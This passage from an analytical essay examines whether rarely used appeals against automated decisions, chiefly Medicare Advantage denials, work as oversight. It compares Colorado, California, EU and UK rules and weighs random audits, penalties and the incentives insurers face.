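The exemptions matter even more for medical care. The act treats insurers as compliant if they fall under an existing Colorado law against unfair discrimination by insurance algorithms. It also exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law HIPAA, which include health insurers, from most of its requirements, except in employment decisions. These organisations must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. A Colorado patient whose insurer refuses an MRI therefore gets no new right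 to a human review, although the act might otherwise cover a code-matching program like Cigna's PxDx.

It is also unclear how much the act will help people who rely on public benefits. Its list of covered subjects includes benefits, but its duties apply to a "person doing business in Colorado", which may not include a state agency.

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on January 1, 2027, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Morrison Foerster explains that the rules let people opt out of automated decisions and ask how the software is used before anything has gone wrong. An opt-out could prevent an error that an appeal would only correct later, but people still have to know about it and use it.

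The table compares the European and Colorado laws. None of them expressly requires an institution that reverses one decision to reopen similar ones.

| Law | What the institution must do unasked | What the person must do | Contestation failures it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, since 2018 | Avoid decisions by software alone unless an exception applies | Ask for an explanation or human intervention | Opacity, lack of a forum and some lack of evidence |
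| EU AI Act, oversight duty from December 2027 | Make human oversight possible and assign people to it | Ask for an explanation, then challenge the decision under another law | Opacity |
| UK rules, since February 2026 | Tell people about the decision | Ask for human intervention | Opacity, lack of a forum and some lack of evidence |
| Colorado's 2024 act, never in effect | Take reasonable care, manage risks and assess impacts | Correct data and appeal | Opacity, lack of a forum and some lack of evidence |
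| Colorado's 2026 act, from January 2027 | Give notice before and after the decision | Correct data and request a review | Opacity, some lack of evidence, and lack of a forum or standards where review is commercially reasonable |

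## Can appeals that few people make serve as oversight?

Oversight of a decision system should do four things: provide relief to people who received a wrong decision (remedy), reveal faults in the system (detection), discourage the institution from making more wrong decisions (deterrence), and give people good reason to accept its decisions as fair (legitimacy). When few people appeal, appeals serve some of these functions much better than others. For example, a single appeal can expose a bad rule but leave almost everyone the rule harmed without relief.

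### Who gets relief?

An appeal normally corrects the decision in only one person's case, so the value of appeals as a remedy depends on how many of the people harmed they reach. In Medicare Advantage, appeals probably correct fewer than half of wrong denials, and the only direct measurement found that they corrected 21%.

Low appeal rates long predate automated decisions. *The New Due Process* (Marcus, Engstrom and Setzer, 2026) cites a 1965 study of several hundred people whom welfare agencies had refused aid. All of them had a right to a hearing, but only two knew enough about the process to use it.

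The law professor Jerry Mashaw argued in the early 1970s that appeals could not ensure accurate decisions in mass programs such as disability benefits. As Marcus and colleagues recount, Mashaw thought appeals depended on claimants who were "aggressive, knowledgeable about the program, and skillful in developing and presenting facts", or who could find someone like that to help. Few claimants fit that description. He wanted the agency itself to look for errors. It would set standards for accuracy, fairness and speed, continually audit its decisions against them, and respond to recurring failures with training or extra staff.

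In 1975, Henry Friendly, a federal judge, proposed that a neutral official, rather than the two sides, take the main responsibility for gathering the facts for a hearing. The official could ask for a crucial test result that a patient's doctor never sent, but this would help only patients who appealed.

Mashaw's audits could find that patient's case only if it was in the sample. An agency that audits 2% of its files will correct the mistakes it finds there, but most other people with a wrong decision will hear nothing unless the agency then searches for them. Until it does, a person can get their own case reopened only by appealing.

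### Fire alarms and police patrols

A complaint that helps only one person can still be useful, because others can learn from it that the system has a fault. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) compares two ways for the US Congress to supervise government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress inspects an agency's work whether or not anyone has complained. In "fire alarm" oversight, it waits for the people affected to report a problem. Fire alarms can take less of Congress's time, because it doesn't have to review the many decisions that nobody disputes. A legislature that rarely inspects an agency may therefore still be supervising it.

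Colorado moved from patrols towards alarms when its 2026 act dropped yearly impact assessments but kept human review on request.

Neither method is always reliable. Lupia and McCubbins point out in *Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (1994) that direct inspection takes time and effort, which defeats part of the purpose of delegating the work. An outsider who reports a problem may have reasons to mislead. Anyone who relies on fire alarms therefore needs to know something about the motives of the people who raise them.

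Although patients have an obvious motive to say that a denial was wrong, a reviewer can check what they say against the medical records, and the work of appealing discourages many baseless complaints. A successful appeal is therefore fairly good evidence that something went wrong, even if it was only a missing document, but it is much harder to learn anything when patients don't appeal.

People who are unhappy with an agency can complain to Congress, whereas a Medicare Advantage patient appeals first to the plan that issued the denial. If the plan reverses the denial, the independent reviewer never sees the case. CMS receives only totals, which don't show whether 500 reversals came from 500 unrelated mistakes or from one faulty rule.

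### When a few complaints are enough

A small number of appeals can reveal a fault that affects everyone in the same way. Let *n* be the number of people a faulty rule harms, and *a* the chance that each of them appeals. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one appeals is:

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ

If a fault affects 40 people and they appeal at the average rate of 11.5%, the chance that at least one of them appeals is 99%. At an appeal rate of 1%, the chance is 33% for 40 people and 98% for 400. A widespread fault will therefore almost always prompt an appeal, even if the appeal rate is very low.

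It also doesn't matter much who appeals. A retired lawyer's appeal would reveal a rule that denies walkers to people who have canes just as well as an appeal by someone with dementia would.

The formula overestimates the chance of an appeal if people don't decide independently. For example, all 40 patients might live in nursing homes where nobody helps with appeals. For an appeal to help others, the reviewer must also notice that the mistake affects them, and somebody with authority must act on it. Tribunal members identified the flaw in Robodebt hundreds of times, but the department went on averaging people's incomes.

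### When complaints hide a fault

Appeals are a poor guide when mistakes vary from case to case and some people are much more likely to appeal than others. In the invented example below, an insurer's software makes the same number of mistakes about patients of a large hospital, which has an appeals clerk, and patients of small clinics, which have none. Every appeal against a wrong denial succeeds.

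| | Hospital patients | Clinic patients |
|---|---|---|
| Denials | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wrong denials | 200 | 200 |
| Appeal rate for wrong denials | 30% | 5% |
| Wrong denials reversed | 60 | 10 |
| Wrong denials left in place | 140 | 190 |

A manager who saw only the reversals would think the software made six times as many mistakes about hospital patients as about clinic patients. If the mistakes about clinic patients then doubled to 400, their reversals would rise only to 20, still a third of the number for hospital patients.

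The reversal rate wouldn't reveal the problem either. If hospital patients also lost 12 appeals against sound denials and clinic patients lost two, the reversal rate would be 83% for both groups.

This could make the software less fair over time. If the insurer trained the next version using successful appeals as examples of mistakes, the software would learn mainly from the hospital's cases. It might improve for the hospital's patients while staying as bad for everyone else.

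Some faults are too expensive for any one person to uncover. Citron (2008), in *Technological Due Process*, observes that working out a computer system's logic has a high fixed cost, while the benefit is spread over many wrong decisions. Suppose an expert would charge $50,000 to find a fault that has cost 400 patients $350 each. Together they have lost $140,000, so the investigation is worthwhile, but no single patient would pay for it. Citron also warns that hearing officers tend to presume that the computer is right, so the few people who object may not get a proper hearing. Citron instead proposes a form of quality control in which officials investigate the system themselves.

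Appeals also reveal almost nothing about mistakes in people's favour. A patient who gets a scan they didn't need has no reason to complain.

### How much does an insurer keep after a wrong denial?

Suppose a Medicare Advantage plan wrongly refuses 1,000 scans that cost $1,000 each, saving $1 million. At the average rates for 2024, patients and doctors appeal 115 of the denials and the plan reverses about 93. The plan pays for those 93 scans and keeps about $907,000.

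More generally, let *W* be the amount that a wrong denial saves, *a* the appeal rate and *r* the reversal rate. If a reversal costs the plan exactly *W*, the plan can expect to keep:

(1 − *ar*)*W*

With the 2024 figures, *ar* is 0.115 × 0.807, or about 0.093, so appeals alone take away only about 9% of *W*, the plan's gain from a wrong denial.

A penalty could remove the rest. If the plan had to pay a penalty *P* for each reversal, in addition to providing the care, it would break even when *arP* = (1 − *ar*)*W*. That gives:

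*P* = *W*(1 − *ar*) / *ar*

This comes to about 9.8*W*, or roughly $9,800 for each reversed denial of a $1,000 scan.

The calculation assumes that people appeal wrong denials, and plans reverse them, at the average rates for all denials. This probably overstates what plans keep, because people seem to appeal wrong denials more often than average and to win more of those appeals. Replacing *ar* with reach improves the calculation, and the table shows how much difference this makes.

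| Chance that a wrong denial gets reversed | Share of *W* the insurer keeps | Penalty per reversal that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Cigna's forecast of appeals against PxDx denials, if all succeed) | 95% | 19*W* |
| 9.3% (average Medicare Advantage rates in 2024) | 91% | 9.8*W* |
| 21% (the audit of denials from 2019) | 79% | 3.8*W* |
| 45% (2024 appeals, if 13% of unappealed denials were wrong) | 55% | 1.2*W* |

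So the 91% is close to the top of the plausible range for Medicare Advantage, and the necessary penalty could be much smaller than 9.8*W*. In every row, though, the insurer keeps more than half of what it saves.

The calculation also leaves out some costs that make wrong denials less profitable. The plan must pay staff to handle the appeal, may lose a dissatisfied member, and may later have to pay for a more serious illness that the scan would have caught. A poor record with the independent reviewer can also lower the plan's star rating. But the calculation understates the profit in other ways, because it treats partial reversals as full ones and ignores what the plan can earn on the money while it waits.

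None of this shows that insurers knowingly deny care that patients are entitled to. An insurer can have a weak incentive to find its mistakes even if none of them are deliberate. If reducing errors costs $200,000 a year and saves the company only $93,000 in reversed denials, it may decide not to reduce them.

The incentive also depends on who gets the savings. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (2003) describes costly investigations of individual cases as the main way to control benefit officials, and notes that governments don't normally reward these officials for each refusal. But the companies that review requests for WISeR can earn a share of the savings, so they have more reason than a salaried official to tolerate wrong denials.

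A large penalty for every reversal could easily backfire. Medicare Advantage plans decide the first appeal themselves, so they could avoid the penalty by upholding more of their own denials. It would be safer to penalise only errors that an outside reviewer or auditor finds. Even then, a plan facing a penalty nearly ten times the cost of a scan might approve almost every scan, including useless ones, and pass the cost on to its members.

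### Why insurers can afford to lose appeals

Medicare Advantage plans reverse about four in five of the denials that people appeal, but they can still be the stronger side. *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, Galanter's 1974 essay about lawsuits and similar disputes, explains how. It distinguishes "one-shotters", such as accident victims, who rarely deal with the courts, from "repeat players", such as insurance companies, which handle many similar cases.

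A repeat player can risk losing one case if its approach works over a thousand, but a patient with a $20,000 bill can't spread the risk across cases and may sensibly accept a poor offer to avoid losing everything.

Repeat players also care about the rules that will apply to later cases. They can settle the disputes they expect to lose and take the promising ones to a judge, so published rulings tend to favour them. A one-shotter has little reason to refuse a settlement just to get a ruling that would help strangers. The Australian government avoided a ruling on Robodebt in this way when it cancelled Madeleine Masterton's debt.

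Reversing a denial can work like such a settlement. The patient gets the scan and has no reason to continue, and the insurer doesn't have to defend its rule to anyone else. Galanter suggests that the most successful repeat players may be "those whose antagonists opt for resignation". By that standard, an insurer benefits most from the large majority of denials that nobody appeals, and its record in the remaining cases matters much less.

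Patients have some advantages too. They can fight as hard as they like without worrying about future dealings with the insurer, and their doctor's office may have handled many appeals before. But the office has to keep dealing with the insurer, and it must consider its own income when deciding which denials to appeal.

*A Classic at 25*, a later commentary on Galanter's essay, argues that nobody had yet shown repeat playing to be important in litigation. Large organisations may instead win because they have more money or stronger cases. Galanter himself presented the essay as a set of conjectures. But the point most relevant to appeals, that settling one person's case leaves the rule in place for everyone else, doesn't depend on who wins more often.

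Sharing information about settlements is one way to weaken this advantage. Galanter mentions that in car accident cases, where lawyers tell each other what insurers have paid, a settlement can work somewhat like a precedent. Published reasons for reversals could work similarly for patients and their doctors.

### Does an unused right still show respect?

People might deserve a chance to object even when a system is very accurate. An audit showing that software is right 95% of the time does not show whether a particular person's case is among the 5% it got wrong. Kaminski and Urban argue that a right to contest AI decisions would continue a long tradition of due process, the principle that authorities must treat people fairly before taking something important from them. They want this right in addition to regulation of whole systems, so evidence that few people appeal does not refute their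 position.

They also distinguish several forms the right could take. It can set precise rules, such as a seven-day deadline, or a looser standard, such as a duty to conduct a reasonable review. It can also focus on procedure or give people a right to a particular result. A patient with a purely procedural right is entitled to a second look at the file, while one with a substantive right could insist on approval if the file met certain criteria. Looser procedural rights are easier to apply to many kinds of decision, but an institution can honour them without changing much.

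A right to appeal can be valuable to people who never use it. Someone who reads a denial, knows how to appeal and concludes that the insurer was correct loses nothing by not appealing. The right is worth much less to someone who has never heard of it or can't manage the paperwork. Jacobus tenBroek, a law professor and disability rights advocate, wrote in 1956 that hearing rights would be a "cynical mockery" of welfare claimants unless officials helped them sort out their evidence and make their case.

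So it matters why people don't appeal. Some people in the Commonwealth Fund's survey weren't sure they had the right to appeal or didn't know whom to contact, so they hadn't really chosen not to. Those who doubted that an appeal would make a difference are harder to classify, because some may have been right while others may have given up on a good case.

The kind of hearing also matters. *How Much of What Quality?* (Mashaw, 1980) suggests that hearings before disability judges served mainly to make decisions acceptable, because most of the cases were so close that either answer could be defended. A legally independent judge who deals with the claimant personally can do that well. The first appeal in Medicare Advantage offers much less reassurance, because the plan reviews its own denial, often on paper.

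A right to appeal can even make first decisions worse if staff treat it as an excuse for poor ones. The insurer's doctor whom Miranda Yaver interviewed had been encouraged to see it that way. That attitude is most harmful where appeals are rare.

Another possibility is a group right to contest AI systems, which *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* proposes in several forms. A disability organisation could then challenge a home care formula on behalf of people too ill to appeal, much as legal aid lawyers did in Arkansas. This would give more people a say in the system's rules, but a complaint about the formula could still miss a mistake in one person's file.

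### What random audits would add and cost

A random audit of unappealed decisions would cover the people whom appeals miss. In the hospital and clinic example, reviewers who read 200 denials from each group would find about 40 mistakes in each, give or take about a dozen, and could see that the two groups had similar error rates. An audit would also show what share of mistakes appeals had corrected, which appeal records alone can't show.

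The sample size depends on how precise the answer has to be, and hardly at all on how many decisions the institution makes. If a physician's review cost $200 per file, an invented but reasonable figure, reviewing the sample of 480 unappealed denials described earlier would cost $96,000. Reviewing all 3.6 million unappealed Medicare Advantage denials would cost $720 million.

Mashaw weighs such spending against the value of correct decisions. In 1980, a disability claim was worth about $30,000 on average, and the government spent less than $500 deciding it. If deciding one more claim in every hundred correctly saved $30,000, the saving would average $300 per claim, enough to justify a 60% increase in administrative spending.

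But Mashaw thought this calculation was too simple. A disability payment moves money from taxpayers to a claimant, so a wrong decision misdirects the $30,000 rather than destroying it. The harm depends on who is affected, and refusing someone who plainly can't work is far worse than refusing a borderline case. Auditors should therefore look mainly for clear and serious errors. For medical care, the price can understate the harm. The walker that one insurer refused cost $112, but a fall without it could cost the patient far more.

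Audits can also fail. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, used to check a random 5–10% of its judges' draft decisions. When the reviewers found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct it before issuing the decision. *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues) used data on nearly 600,000 cases and found that these checks did not appreciably reduce appeals or reversals.

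Ho and colleagues found a possible explanation in the Board's internal records. The program was supposed to measure accuracy as well as improve it, and they concluded that meeting the accuracy target conflicted with correcting errors. An insurer that audits itself could face a similar conflict, since a reviewer who finds more mistakes makes the company look worse. This is a reason to use outside auditors, and it means that an agency can adopt Mashaw's kind of quality control without making it work.

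The timing of an audit matters too. Mashaw criticised the Social Security Administration for reviewing disability awards only after it was too late to correct them. Conditions can also change between audits. Liu found that price changes alone had cut the bias against cheaper homes in Cook County's southern suburbs by nearly a fifth, so a yearly auditor might have mistaken a change in the housing market for an improvement in the valuation system. Software that predicts nursing home stays could likewise become more or less accurate if hospitals start discharging patients earlier or later, even if the software stays the same.

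Auditors also need to be able to reconstruct the original decision. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies keep records of each version of a system so that the same inputs produce the same output when somebody challenges the result. Without those records, an auditor might test a newer version of the software and learn nothing about the earlier denials.

A full program involves further choices, such as who reviews whose work, by what standard, and how the results reach the original decision-makers. The Regulatory Review's *Improving the Quality of Mass Justice* (2022) suggests that a large agency might employ dedicated reviewers for years at a time. A small agency may be unable to afford that and might do better to share reviewers with other agencies.

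Appeals can work better than an audit for detecting a rare fault. Suppose an insurer issues 200,000 denials a year, and a software fault affects 200 of them. A random audit of 480 denials has only a 38% chance of including one of these cases, whereas about 23 of the affected patients would appeal at the average rate. Audits are still better for measuring common mistakes, and appeals can draw attention to a rare one only if somebody compares them with each other.

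Audits could also strengthen deterrence without enormous penalties for individual reversals. *Statistical Adjudication* discusses a proposal for courts to resolve many similar claims by deciding a random sample. A regulator could use the same idea to calculate what an insurer owes. Suppose an insurer has 100,000 unappealed denials, an auditor finds 65 mistakes in a sample of 500, and each mistake saved the insurer $1,000 on average. The insurer has saved an estimated $13 million from about 13,000 wrong denials, and charging it that amount would remove the gain.

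Because of sampling error, the true figure could be anywhere from about $10 million to $16 million, so a cautious regulator might charge the lower amount. Insurers would object to paying for thousands of mistakes that nobody had proved individually. Patients could object too, because the auditor would have identified only 65 of the people who deserved a remedy, and the insurer would still have to find the others.

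### When appeals would count as part of oversight

Appeals don't have to perform every function alone. They can reasonably count as one part of oversight if an institution can show that they meet the following conditions:

- Appeals and other forms of recourse correct at least half of wrong denials. An outside auditor can measure this with random samples of appealed and unappealed decisions.
- That share differs by no more than ten percentage points between groups of patients, such as those with high and low incomes. Landau and colleagues recommend that people of different incomes, languages and education levels should be able to use a challenge process equally well.
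- When a reviewer reverses a denial for a reason that applies to other people, the institution corrects their decisions within 90 days. An auditor can select a sample of these reversals and check what happened to similar cases.
- The institution does not profit from wrong denials, once the auditor has counted refunds, penalties and the cases that nobody appealed.
- At least 80% of people with a recent denial know that they can appeal and how to start, and few of those who don't appeal say that illness or paperwork stopped them. A survey of randomly chosen recipients can test this.

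The exact thresholds are partly a matter of judgment. Half is a practical choice for the first condition because, at that level, a penalty equal to the amount saved cancels the gain from a wrong denial. A stricter threshold would make sense for decisions that can cause permanent harm, such as ending a nursing home stay.

An appeal system that meets only some of these conditions can still be useful. If an institution reliably reopens similar cases, appeals may be a good way to detect faulty rules even though few people make them. But an institution can't establish this from its appeal records alone, because most of the tests require information about people who never appealed. A regulator that relies on appeals for oversight would therefore still need to examine some unappealed decisions itself to find out whether appeals are exposing faulty rules.
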